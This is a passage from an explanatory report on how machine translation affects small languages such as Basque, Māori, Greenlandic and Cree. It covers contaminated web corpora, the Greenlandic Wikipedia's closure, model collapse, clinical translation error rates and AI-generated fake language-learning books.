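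Basque meets that condition, and Māori may too if the newest commercial models are as fluent as users report. The Waikato researchers already have theses, historic newspapers and parliamentary debates that could be used as source material. However, sending these texts to an American company's model would conflict with the team's aim of keeping Māori data under Māori control.

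## Machine-translated web pages and repeated training

In the experiments described so far, developers knew which of their text was machine-written, but a web crawler does not record this. For example, someone who cannot read Greenlandic might run an encyclopedia article through a translation service and post the result on the Greenlandic Wikipedia. A crawler copies the page, a language-identification program labels it Greenlandic, and a developer adds it to the training text for the next translation system. When someone uses that system to translate another article, the translation may contain some of the old mistakes as well as new ones.

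Researchers have measured parts of this loop, but nobody seems to have followed a text all the way round it.

### How much of the web is translated

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine translation indirectly, by counting how many languages each sentence appeared in. Human translators charge for every extra language, while a machine can add twenty at almost no cost, so a sentence that exists in many languages is more likely to have been machine-translated than one that exists in two.

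Thompson and colleagues began with ccMatrix, a collection of sentence pairs from 32 snapshots of Common Crawl. The LASER encoder had paired the sentences in different languages that it scored as most similar. The researchers merged pairs that shared a sentence, so that "hello" and *hola*, and "hello" and *olá*, became one group of three. This gave them 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

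About 9.4 percent of the English sentences and 17.5 percent of the French sentences on the crawled pages had a translation. These figures include originals as well as translations, whether human or machine, so they do not measure how much of the text was machine-translated. On average, a translated sentence from the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for the ten languages with the least text.

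| Languages in which the sentence exists | Share of all sentences in the collection | Estimated translation quality | Average length in English (characters) | Share classed as "conversation and opinion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 103.7 | 22.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86.0 | 29.9% |
| 5 to 7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71.2 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 59.9 | 40.1% |

Thompson and colleagues found that the more languages a sentence existed in, the worse its translations were. This held in all eight translation directions they scored, and sentence length did not explain it. They conclude that machines made most of the translations of sentences that exist in many languages. Because most translated sentences in smaller languages exist in many languages, they conclude that a large fraction of all web text in those smaller languages is machine-made.

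The conclusion about smaller languages is an inference, because all eight directions were between English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese. The quality-estimation model was trained on ratings of languages like these. The share of sentences with a translation is also unknown for the 36 languages with the least text, since nobody had published their total sentence counts. The most direct evidence comes from the makers of ParaCrawl, another web collection. They told Thompson and colleagues that, for small languages covered by popular translation services, simple rules for removing the output of common website translation plug-ins discard most of the collected sentence pairs.

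The crawls date from December 2017 to February 2020, before chat assistants and NLLB, and the share of machine-translated text has probably risen since then. Thompson and colleagues did not expect their findings to apply to languages that no translation service covered, but services now cover many more languages, so the problem can affect those too.

The table also shows a change in subject matter. To find out what the "conversation and opinion" sentences were, the team searched the web for 100 of them. Most came from articles that took little effort or knowledge to write, on topics such as being taken seriously at work, deciding to be happy, or tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of translation, so the articles were probably written in English and then translated, likely for advertising revenue. Translating this material into a small language fills its web with generic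 advice. Even if every translation were perfect, a model trained on that text would learn from a poor sample of what the language's speakers write about.

LASER gave machine translations higher similarity scores than human ones in all seven translation directions the team checked, by about 2.8 points on average. Developers who use it to find sentence pairs for training collections therefore tend to select machine output, which makes the problem worse. This is probably because LASER was itself trained as part of a small translation system.

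Thompson and colleagues suggest using their method as a filter that removes sentences found in many languages. That might work well for a language like Basque. For the smallest languages it could do serious harm, because it could remove translations of the Bible, which exists in more languages than any other text and was translated with the most care.

### What crawled collections contain

A separate problem is that the text may not be in the language at all. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, recruited 51 volunteers to read samples of about 100 sentences from each of 205 single-language parts of five public web collections. In 87 of the 205, fewer than half the sentences were usable, and in 15 there was not one correct sentence. These are some of the results for two collections of running text, mC4 (the multilingual version of C4) and OSCAR:

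| Collection | Language | Sentences in the collection | In the right language | In another language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mC4 | Hawaiian | 84,312 | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| mC4 | Samoan | 98,467 | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| mC4 | Shona | 326,392 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| OSCAR | Guaraní | 81 | 81% | 2% | 16% |
| OSCAR | Quechua | 425 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| OSCAR | Basque | 1,099,498 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

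Much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana, and much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda. A language-identification program can choose only from the languages it was trained on, so it labels text in any other language as whichever one looks most similar. Developers rarely noticed these errors because they looked at whole collections rather than individual languages. Across the mC4 samples, 93 percent of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by how much text they had, but only 72 percent when every language counted equally.

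Kreutzer and colleagues did not audit Māori, but University of Waikato researchers examined the Māori part of C4 and found that much of it was poor or not Māori, which fits the results for Hawaiian and Samoan. They then further trained mT5, a Google model already trained on mC4, on English–Māori pairs. Given "Hine and Moana, these kits are yours", it produced *Ko Hine, ko Moana, ko ēnei taonga e whai ake nei*, which is roughly "Hine, Moana, these treasures that follow". The output looks like Māori, but it changes the kits to treasures and omits that they belong to Hine and Moana. The mislabelled text may have contributed to these errors, as may the small size of the model and of the Waikato team's own data.

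Neither of these checks counted machine translations. The volunteers marked a sentence as correct if it was natural text in the right language, and were told to be forgiving, so a fluent machine translation would usually have passed. Kreutzer and colleagues say that not measuring the machine-generated share is an important gap in their audit, and that their scheme needed a category for sentences in the right language that sound unnatural. The perfect result for Basque therefore means that the text was in Basque, but gives very little indication of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

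The audit offers some evidence that training on bad web text produces worse models. For 21 languages, Kreutzer and colleagues compared the share of correct sentences with the quality of translation into English by a system trained on similar collections. Translation quality correlated with the share of correct sentences (0.44), but more strongly with the amount of data (0.66) and the estimated number of correct sentences (0.73). For translation from English, the correlation with the share of correct sentences was weaker (0.32) and could be due to chance. The faults they counted were mostly wrong languages and mismatched sentence pairs, so the results are only weak evidence about the effects of fluent machine translation.

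### Wikipedia in small languages

Bad translations can enter training data especially easily through Wikipedia. Anyone can publish there, and developers trust its text enough to commonly repeat it several times when pretraining a language model. Wikipedia may also be one of the few online sources of running text in a small language.

The best-documented case is Greenlandic, which about 57,000 people speak, most of them Inuit. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Pam, 2025) quotes the opening of Jacob Judah's MIT Technology Review article of the same name. The Greenlandic Wikipedia dates from around 2003, and by about 2021 hundreds of people had contributed some 1,500 articles. Kenneth Wehr, a German who had moved to Copenhagen to study Greenlandic, then took over managing it and began by deleting almost everything.

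In September 2025 the Language Committee, the volunteers who decide which language editions Wikipedia has, agreed to close the Greenlandic edition. *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* gives the committee's reasons. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in twenty years, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and later tools such as Google Translate, had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language. The only active administrator had been deleting this text. The committee also cited a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. Anything worth keeping would move to the Incubator, the site where new editions develop.

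Almost all of the hundreds of contributors to the Greenlandic Wikipedia came from outside Greenland. The number of articles mostly reflected their enthusiasm, though it looked like a sign of health. Wehr's deletions did not remove the old text from copies that developers had already downloaded.

In Judah's article, volunteers who work on four other editions, all in African languages, estimate that 40 to 60 percent of articles are uncorrected machine translations. The magazine checked the Inuktitut edition itself and estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. The African figures are informal, and volunteers who correct bad pages may overestimate how many there are. Even if the true share were half as high, a developer could not treat those editions as native text.

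Small Wikipedia editions need not end up like the Greenlandic one. Wikipedia in Nawat, an Indigenous language of El Salvador, became an official edition in January 2026 after 16 years in the Incubator. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), the project had been dormant until a group revived it by mobilising the community and training people to edit. The Incubator's requirements, which include evidence that speakers want the edition, partly protect against the Greenlandic outcome, but the Greenlandic edition did not have to keep meeting them after it opened.

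### New rules, mostly for English

In March 2026, the English Wikipedia restricted AI translation when its editors adopted a guideline against adding text generated by large language models to any article. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support for the change in a discussion among more than 40 editors. The previous guideline had banned only using AI to generate whole new articles.

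Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content has an exception for translation. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reports that editors may use a language model to translate an article from another edition into English if they follow separate guidance. According to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, an editor must know the source language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct, and must also remove anything the model invented and check the original article's sources.

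Editors have also imposed stricter terms on one organisation, the Open Knowledge Association, which pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of France cited a page of a book that does not mention the family, and that an article on the 1879 French Senate election had paragraphs based on unrelated material. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who found these errors, had checked the first few translations on the list, so these were not the worst examples from a large sample.

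Under the new terms, an association translator who receives four warnings within six months for text that its sources don't support will be blocked if it happens again. Other editors may then delete that person's work without checking it, unless somebody takes responsibility for it. A job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, with 5 to 20 articles expected each week. Jonathan Zimmermann, the association's founder, told 404 Media that there was no fixed quota and that some of the worst cases came from people who worked unusually fast. He has added a check by a second language model alongside human review, and argues that the same standards should apply to every editor.

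He has a point, since an unpaid volunteer can make the same mistakes. But the bigger weakness of these rules is that they protect the English edition, which needs them least. Machine translation works best into English, and the site has thousands of active editors who can spot-check doubtful articles. Each language edition makes its own rules, and one in Greenlandic or Inuktitut would need the opposite condition, that editors know the language they are writing in, and somebody to enforce it.

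In October 2026 Wikipedia's editing software began to warn users in all languages when they paste text that carries hidden markers from a major chatbot. The warning presumably misses the output of ordinary translation services, which produced much of the Greenlandic text. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, wants AI to make translation easier for its volunteers, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers*. That would help editions whose fluent editors lack time, but in editions without fluent editors it would mainly make it easier to publish text that nobody can check.

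### Model collapse

If models keep learning from the output of earlier models, errors may build up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) defines model collapse as the gradual decline in a model's performance when developers repeatedly train it on its own output, and attributes this decline to the progressive loss of information about the real data.

The best-known demonstration of the effects of repeated training is a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

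The earlier example of two Basque words for "hospital", *ospitale* (70 percent) and *erietxe* (30 percent), shows in simplified form how information disappears. A model learns these shares from n mentions of hospitals, then writes n new mentions, choosing between the words at random in the same proportions. The next model learns only from those new mentions. The share of *erietxe* will rise or fall a little by chance, and if a round contains no *erietxe*, no later model can recover the word.

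Variety here can mean the probability that two mentions picked at random use different words. On average, it shrinks in each round by the factor

1 − 1/n

Ten rounds remove about 1 percent of the variety when there are 1,000 mentions, but about 65 percent when there are only ten. Rare words disappear first in any language, and in a language with little text most words are rare.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that collapse happens because each round of training discards the previous data, whereas on the web new text joins the old. When they kept the original text and added each model's output to it, collapse no longer occurred.

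The hospital example shows why. Let v be the expected squared error in a model's estimate of the share of *erietxe* when it learns from one batch of n native mentions. If each batch replaces the last, the expected squared error after t rounds is about t·v, so it keeps growing. If each new batch joins all the earlier ones, the batch in round t makes up only 1/t of the text. Its random error then shifts the estimate by only 1/t as much, and adds v/t² to the expected squared error. The total is

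v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.65v, however many rounds there are. After ten rounds the error is about 10v with replacement and 1.55v with accumulation, although native text is by then only a tenth of the collection.

This is a strong reply to the claim that machine text on the web must ruin future models. But it depends on the errors being random, so that they partly cancel out. A translation system that always chooses the likeliest word leaves *erietxe* out of every batch. Even if the native text is kept, the word's share is then 30/t percent after t rounds, or 3 percent after ten. Gerstgrasser and colleagues produced all their synthetic text by random sampling and left text produced without randomness for future work. Translation systems usually pick the likeliest wording, or something close to it.

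### When native text hardly grows

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that even when accumulating synthetic text avoids collapse, the resulting model can be worse than one trained on the real data alone. It also describes a different approach, in which developers add only the newest model's output to the real data. This avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small.

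A third remedy is to add new native text in every round, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* lists alongside keeping the old data. In the hospital example, if each round added as many native mentions as machine ones, the share of *erietxe* would settle at 15 percent, which is half what it should be, but a model could still learn the word.

Basque probably comes closest to this case. Its newspapers, broadcasters and schools produce new text every day, and the text in the corpus built for Latxa is large enough to outweigh a good deal of machine output. Greenlandic and Inuktitut are much nearer to the case where the amount of native text stays the same while machine text accumulates, and a translation service can add more in a day than speakers publish in a year. Māori is in between, because its speakers write more than before, but much of the good text that developers use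 is historic or official and grows slowly or not at all.

To keep the native text, a developer must also be able to identify it. In the experiments, the researchers had the original data in a separate file. The web has no such file, and native and machine-translated text in a small language may already be mixed by the time someone tries to separate them. A dated collection from before machine translation covered the language would solve much of the problem. Common Crawl's older snapshots could provide one for most of the languages that gained a translation service only in the last few years.

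Bathla and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a closed loop in a small language, training a model on its own translations into Odia. That was an extreme case, with a very small model and no native Odia in the loop. Web collections still contain native text, along with translations from several companies' systems, whose errors may partly cancel out.

### A toy model of the loop

A few lines of arithmetic show how much the share of translated text could matter. This is a toy model with invented numbers, meant to show how the quantities interact and not to forecast anything. Let e be the share of sentences with an error in the text that today's system writes, h the same share in native text, and s the share of the training text that is machine-translated. The next system's error rate is then

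e′ = b + k · [s·e + (1 − s)·h]

The part in brackets is the error rate of the training text. The number k is how much of that error the new system reproduces, and b is the error rate it would have even with perfect training text. Repeating the calculation brings the error rate to a fixed point, where e′ equals e:

e* = (b + k·(1 − s)·h) / (1 − k·s)

If b = 0.05, k = 0.8 and h = 0.02, the first system, trained only on native text, has an error rate of 6.6 percent.

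| Round of training | s = 0.2 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 8.4% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 9.2% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 7.5% | 9.6% | 16.1% |
| Fixed point | 7.5% | 9.7% | 18.4% |

When a fifth of the text is translated, the loop adds about one percentage point to the error rate. When nine-tenths is translated, the error rate nearly triples, and much of the increase takes several rounds to appear. The error rate levels off in both cases, so "doom spiral" is too strong a description of this version of the loop. If the amount of native text stays fixed while translations keep arriving, s moves towards 1 and the fixed point moves towards b / (1 − k), which is 25 percent.

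The fixed point is very sensitive to k. At s = 0.9, it is 9.3 percent if k is 0.5 and 52 percent if k is 1. It also depends on b, which falls as translation systems improve. Reducing b from 0.05 to 0.02 lowers the fixed point at s = 0.9 to 7.7 percent, close to what the weaker system reaches with only a fifth of its text translated. Better systems could therefore offset a lot of contamination, and the newest general models have improved quickly in some small languages. But the formula treats all translated text as if today's system had written it. Real collections also contain pages from older, worse systems, and Thompson and colleagues point out that much of the machine translation on the web is probably very poor by modern standards.

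The evidence for each of the four quantities the loop depends on is uneven:

- **The translated share, s.** For large languages, researchers have counted how many sentences have a translation. The machine-made share in small languages is an inference from that count, plus the informal estimates for a few Wikipedia editions.
- **The error rate of machine text, e.** Speakers have measured this directly in some languages, as in the 2023 Basque pretraining experiment. For most small languages nobody has done so.
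- **The error rate of native text, h.** The only figures are for related faults, such as text in the wrong language. Missing macrons and mixed spellings mean that it is not zero for Māori.
- **The share of errors passed on, k.** Nobody has measured it. Experiments with translated training text show that models do pick up its habits, but they differ by skill, with natural phrasing suffering far more than grammar in the Swedish tests. A single value of k for all errors is therefore the model's crudest simplification.

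A developer could measure k fairly simply by adding known errors to clean Basque text at several rates, training the same small model on each version, and counting how many of the errors each model reproduces. Speakers can most directly change s, the translated share. In the toy model, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.5 by removing machine-translated pages nearly halves the final error rate. In an edition of 1,500 articles, one person who reads the language could remove that many pages in a few weeks.

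## What translation errors cost speakers

A bad translation can mislead readers before it reaches any training data. How often this happens depends largely on the reader's language, so a service that works well for one hospital patient can be nearly useless to a patient who speaks another language.

### Unequal error rates

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compares machine and professional translation at Seattle Children's Hospital. The researchers divided 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had given to families into 148 sections of 30 to 80 words. Microsoft's translation service and professional translators each translated every section into four languages. Other professionals then scored the errors without knowing who or what had made them. An error counted as clinically important if it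 could delay or impair care, or harm the patient.

| Language | Sections with a clinically important error, machine | Sections with a clinically important error, professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Somali isn't unusually hard to translate, since the professionals made fewer important errors in it than in Chinese. Only two people scored each language, and one pair may have been stricter than another. But the same person always scored both versions of a text, so the gap between machine and professional translations within each language is fairly reliable.

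The hospital also tried to improve the system by training it on its own translated documents, of which 1,917 were in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Staff thought this improved only the Vietnamese translations. Microsoft had not enabled this kind of training for Somali.

A single figure for the whole service would hide all this. The average error rate is

average = Σ w · e

where the sum runs over the languages, w is the share of the text that goes to readers of a language, and e is the error rate in that language. Suppose a hospital sends out 1,000 sections, mostly in Spanish. The quantities below are invented, and the error rates are those of the Seattle study.

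| Language | Sections sent | Sections with an important error |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 900 | 61 |
| Vietnamese | 50 | 20 |
| Chinese | 40 | 21 |
| Somali | 10 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 111 |

The average error rate is 11 percent, which is close to the Spanish rate but far below the Somali rate. It also gives the vendor the wrong incentive, because a vendor that judges itself by this average would work on Spanish. Lowering the Spanish rate from 7 to 5 percent would prevent about 16 errors, while lowering the Somali rate to the professionals' 13 percent would prevent only eight. Weighting the four languages equally gives an average of 48 percent, which doesn't describe either service well because it is about half the Somali rate and seven times the Spanish rate.

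An average over all speakers of a language can also hide the results for people whose dialect rarely appears in writing. Publishing an error rate for each group, or at least the worst one, would address this, but it requires a test in every language, and most small languages have none for medical text. Equal rates alone would be a poor goal, since a vendor could achieve them by making its Spanish translations worse.

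### Who can notice an error

A reader needs two things to catch a mistranslation: the original text and a good command of both languages. Few readers have both.

| Reader | Has the original | Reads the small language | Likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator or bilingual editor | yes | well | nearly every kind of error |
| Fluent speaker who gets only the translation | no | well | nonsense and odd wording |
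| Learner | sometimes | a little | very little |
| Official who ordered the translation | yes | no | English words left in, or the wrong script |

Fluent speakers are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because they miss errors that make sense. Two of Martos and colleagues' examples show the difference. In one, a warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry", and any reader would know that something had gone wrong. In the other, the translation kept "I do not feel good" and dropped the instruction to take rescue medicine. The second error ranked as more harmful, and a parent with only the translation could not have known about it. (Martos and colleagues don't attribute these examples to the machine or to the professionals.)

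### Clinics and disaster relief

Spoken translation shows a similar gap between languages. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, used 14 passages from recordings of American doctors talking to patients. Early this year a researcher read each passage into Google Translate for six languages, and trained interpreters translated the same passages. Professional translators translated both versions back into English, and a clinician judged the errors. Google's versions had a clinically significant error in 33 percent of passages, compared with 5 percent for the interpreters. Google's rate was 14 percent for Spanish and Vietnamese (4 of 28 passages) and 43 percent for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili (24 of 56). These samples are small, and translating back into English may have added errors to both sides.

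Patients may not understand even an accurate translation. *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent for individuals with limited English proficiency* (2026) compared machine-translated and professionally translated Bengali booklets about cancer drugs. The machine translations had more critical errors, but only 16 percent of readers across the two groups understood the treatment's goal. Participants understood the goal better with a consent form in both languages, which also lets a bilingual relative check the translation against the English.

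The Seattle study and the Google study counted errors that could harm patients, but didn't follow patients to see whether any were harmed. Neither study included an Indigenous language, and there seems to be no comparable test of medical translation into Māori or Basque.

The best-known translation failure in Indigenous languages came from a contractor. After the remnants of Typhoon Merbok hit western Alaska in September 2022, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid a California company to translate disaster aid information into Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’* (Thiessen, 2023) takes its title from one of the translated passages. Another document was entirely in Inuktitut, a Canadian language. The linguist Gary Holton traced many of the words to accounts of daily life that a researcher had recorded on the Russian side of the Bering Strait in the 1940s.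 Somebody had apparently copied the words and put them in random order. The company did not explain how this happened, and nobody has shown that machine translation was involved.

FEMA fired the company that botched its Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translations of Merbok relief information, and said that nobody had lost aid because of the errors. Julia Jimmie, a Yup'ik translator at the radio station KYUK, immediately found the text unintelligible. In KTOO's *Company to refund FEMA for botched Yup’ik and Iñupiaq translations*, she guesses that the company thought the languages were dying out and that nobody would notice. The case led to a federal civil rights investigation, covered in Alaska Public Media's *FEMA under investigation after unintelligible Merbok relief information was sent to Alaska* (2023). Nobody at FEMA checked the text with a speaker, so a machine translation would have gone through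 just as easily.

According to *Can AI translate Native languages in times of disaster* in High Country News, FEMA now hires only vendors based in Alaska for these languages and requires a second check of every translation. When another typhoon, Halong, struck the region in October 2025, a Minneapolis company that combines AI with human translators began recruiting Yup'ik speakers. FEMA would not say whether it planned to use the company there. Several speakers doubted that AI could handle Yup'ik, but the article reports no faulty AI translation from that storm.

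### Fake books for learners

Learners are especially easy to mislead, and sellers on Amazon have been offering them books full of invented language. The Plains Cree, Ojibwe and Blackfoot books have nearly identical covers and cost 45 to 65 Canadian dollars.

In *AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, the linguist Arppe (2024) checked the first entries in the Plains Cree volumes' lists of most frequent words. Five of the eight verbs and three of the seven nouns were entirely wrong. *Amisk*, "beaver", was listed as "time", and *êkwa*, "and", was listed as "thing". The verbs start with "have", "do", "be" and "know", which are among the most common verbs in English, so the lists probably began in English, and even a correct version would have taught learners the wrong words first.

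Arppe then asked ChatGPT for common Cree words and got a similar mixture. It correctly gave *mīcisow* as a verb for eating, but then listed the same word as an adjective meaning "good". Asked only about *wapahtam*, it correctly answered "to see". Translation systems also fill gaps with errors like these.

The evidence that an AI system wrote the books is fairly strong, though nobody has proved it. APTN News' *Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book after being contacted by APTN* reports that its journalists found no trace of a Cree expert named Thomas Bear, the supposed author, and that a search for the book's ISBN found nothing. Three AI detectors classed the introduction as entirely machine-written, though such programs are often wrong. Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor, saw within seconds that most of the words were mistranslated or invented. The book was about adjectives,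 which Cree hardly has because it mostly uses verbs to describe things.

Amazon removed the book and several others after APTN News asked about them. Similar titles stayed on sale, and an Ojibwe series that had disappeared came back under new listings. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text and translations, but it relies on them to be honest.

Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic, who coordinates language work for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario, bought the Ojibwe verb book. In Becking's *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, she warns that new learners will feel hurt and discouraged when they use what the book taught them, and will then have to unlearn it. For a language with few teachers, losing learners is a greater harm than the money wasted on a book. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can AI help revitalize Indigenous languages* cites a December 2024 newspaper report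 about similar books for Abenaki. In March 2026, CBC's *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* reported warnings about AI-generated dictionaries and elders' teachings online.

### Basque at work

Basque speakers have good reason to use machine translation, because the local services are decent and much of public life is still conducted in Spanish. In 2021, Elia translated over 610 million words for about 600,000 users, and 58 percent of the translations were from Spanish into Basque. If the same share applies to words, Elia produced about 350 million words of Basque that year, as much as all the native text in the largest corpus that Urbizu and colleagues used for pretraining in 2023. Most of this translated Basque was probably in emails, forms and school essays that never reached the web.

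The usage figures come from *Itzulinguru* (Amezaga, Apodaka and Basurto, 2025), a project led by the Basque Sociolinguistics Cluster and a University of the Basque Country research group. Between November 2023 and February 2024, 25 workplaces, newsrooms, schools and university courses each tried a new way of using machine translation. The project found that translation tools could help people produce more Basque text and depend less on others to write it, and few participants resisted the change.

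The trials also revealed weak skills in both Basque and Spanish, and a habit of accepting translations unread. Amezaga and colleagues recommend editing any formal text both before and after translation. They also want organisations to record a text's history, for example with a symbol or metadata that identifies a translation. Such labels, proposed with teachers and editors in mind, would also help developers keep machine-translated Basque out of training data.

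The participants already favoured Basque and the conclusions are mostly qualitative, so the project's findings are weak evidence about workplaces where few people care which language they use. The project's long-term concerns are predictions, mainly that people will have less reason to learn another language once a machine can translate every conversation. This is a serious concern for Basque, since most new speakers learn it outside the home. But the same tool lets a Basque speaker write a report in Basque for a colleague who reads only Spanish, instead of having to write it in Spanish. Whether translation helps or harms Basque probably depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

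### One standard form

Translation systems usually write the most likely form, so dialect forms can disappear from their output, as rarer words can. In standard Basque, "I have seen it" is *ikusi dut*, while many speakers in Bizkaia say *ikusi dot*. Someone who machine-translates a message from Spanish for a Bizkaian friend gets the standard form, even if they might otherwise have written in dialect.

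Amezaga and colleagues expect translation software to help set language norms, alongside the academies, dictionaries and press that have traditionally set them. They think this could strengthen rigid norms, because software makes rules easy to apply. They also think users might react against the software's style and deliberately write differently. No one has yet measured either effect.

Standardisation is much older than machine translation. Basque's language academy developed a standard written form for the whole territory in the late 1960s, and schools and broadcasters have spread it since. Translation software adds to the pressure to use the standard in private messages, where speakers were freer to use their own forms.

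Cleaning Māori training data can erase regional spellings. Writers in the Waikato region often double their long vowels on purpose, and a program that restores macrons by changing every *teenaa* to *tēnā* removes their spelling along with the mistakes. Leaving the text uncleaned doesn't protect dialects either, because a system trained on it can mix their forms. Developers could avoid both problems by labelling text by region and letting users choose a region, but they would need enough text from each one.

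### Māori translators

*Market analysis for translators and interpreters of te reo Māori* (Reid and Dixon, 2025), written for the Māori Language Commission, forecasts that demand for translators in New Zealand will rise from 263 in 2024 to 365 in 2040, while supply will rise from 262 to 333, leaving a shortage of 32. It also forecasts a shortage of interpreters, who work with speech, with demand for 250 in 2040 and a supply of 228.

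The forecast assumes that AI will cut the growth in demand for translators by 0.71 percentage points a year. Reid and Dixon took the figure from an American study in which the job losses were mostly in marketing translation, and they warn that it may not suit New Zealand. In their sensitivity test, changing the figure by 0.1 points changes demand in 2040 by about six translators. They call this negligible, and it is small compared with the total demand of 365, but it is a large share of the forecast shortage of 32. If AI cut growth by about 1.25 points a year instead of 0.71, the shortage would disappear.

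Other parts of the model are just as uncertain. The census doesn't record which language a translator works in, so Reid and Dixon used Māori ethnicity as a stand-in. They also assumed that government demand would grow by 5 percent a year, although translators have lost work since 2023. Commission staff attributed that loss mainly to cuts in government spending, not to AI.

Reid and Dixon expect AI to take over some routine work and to make translators with deep cultural knowledge more valuable. They recommend combining human expertise with software. But routine jobs may be where new translators gain experience, though there is no single route into the profession. If beginners find less paid work, there may eventually be too few experts to check the software's translations.

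### The case for imperfect translation

Comparing a machine with a professional translator can be misleading when no professional is available. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) cites a finding that only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. *Beyond translation* (2026), a review of AI interpreting in health care, cites evidence that any language assistance improves comprehension and that patients often find even imperfect machine interpretation reassuring, though reassurance is a benefit only when the translation is right.

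Whether a bad translation is better than none depends on the error rate and on how much an error costs. Let B be the benefit of a correct section compared with no translation, H the harm of a section with an important error, and e the error rate. On average, the translation helps if

(1 − e) · B > e · H, or H / B < (1 − e) / e

At the Seattle error rates, machine translation into Spanish does more good than harm unless an error does nearly 14 times as much harm as a correct section does good. The limit is about 1.5 for Vietnamese and 0.9 for Chinese. For Somali it is 0.09, so translation is worthwhile only if an error does less than a tenth as much harm as a correct section does good. That is hard to believe for medical instructions, but quite plausible for a news story or a shop's opening hours. The limit is higher when readers can recognise a bad passage and ignore it, and lower when they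 have an alternative, such as a relative who reads English.

Accuracy rates also depend on whether they are measured by sentence or by section. *Beyond translation* reports a 2025 study in which over 90 percent of sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese, a much better result than Seattle's for Chinese. But if 90 percent of sentences are correct and errors are independent, a five-sentence section is entirely correct only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). The studies also used different systems and texts, and the Seattle texts were untidy instructions that families had received.

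Human checking removes much of the risk. In *A Research-Based Guide*, on launching translation systems for small languages, Ortega and Church (2023) argue that companies with weak systems should have people check the output and should limit the system to a narrow subject. They measure quality by the translation edit rate, the number of corrections per 100 words. They consider 50 to 70 acceptable for a small language and anything above 90 nearly useless. At 70, a translator may well prefer to start from scratch, so checking saves the most work in languages that machines already write fairly well, such as Basque and probably Māori.

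The news publisher Stuff's Māori pilot is an example of this approach. Before it began, according to Microsoft, Stuff published one or two articles a day in Māori and more than a hundred in English. Reid and Dixon give a typical price of 60 New Zealand cents a word for translation into Māori, so translating a hundred 500-word articles would cost about NZ$30,000 a day, which no news publisher would pay. Publishing checked machine drafts could make far more current news available in Māori than translators could produce alone.

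Microsoft, a partner in the project, gives no results in its announcement, such as how many articles appeared or how much the editors changed. The announcement has a Māori version, credited to both AI and Stuff's translator. In one place that version has *nga* instead of the *ngā* used elsewhere, and it has *miharo* instead of *mīharo* ("amazing"). A reader will understand both words despite the missing macrons, but a developer who collects the page as checked Māori will also collect the errors.

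## Who controls the language data

Most developers who train AI on small languages collect text from the web without asking the speakers. Many Māori scholars object to this even when the resulting system writes good Māori. They appeal to Indigenous data sovereignty, the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern the collection, ownership and use of data about them, including language data.

### The Māori argument

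The Waikato researchers who tried to build a Māori assistant make this argument in *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*. They see a loss of sovereignty in the very fact that some AI models now handle te reo Māori well. They state their reasoning briefly, but it seems to have four steps:

1. The language belongs to Māori collectively, and Māori people have kept it alive.
2. Companies train models on Māori text without asking them.
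3. People turn to those models, instead of to speakers, for Māori words and texts.
4. The companies gain influence over what counts as good Māori, and Māori lose it.

Better output makes people more likely to rely on the models, so fluency doesn't answer the objection.

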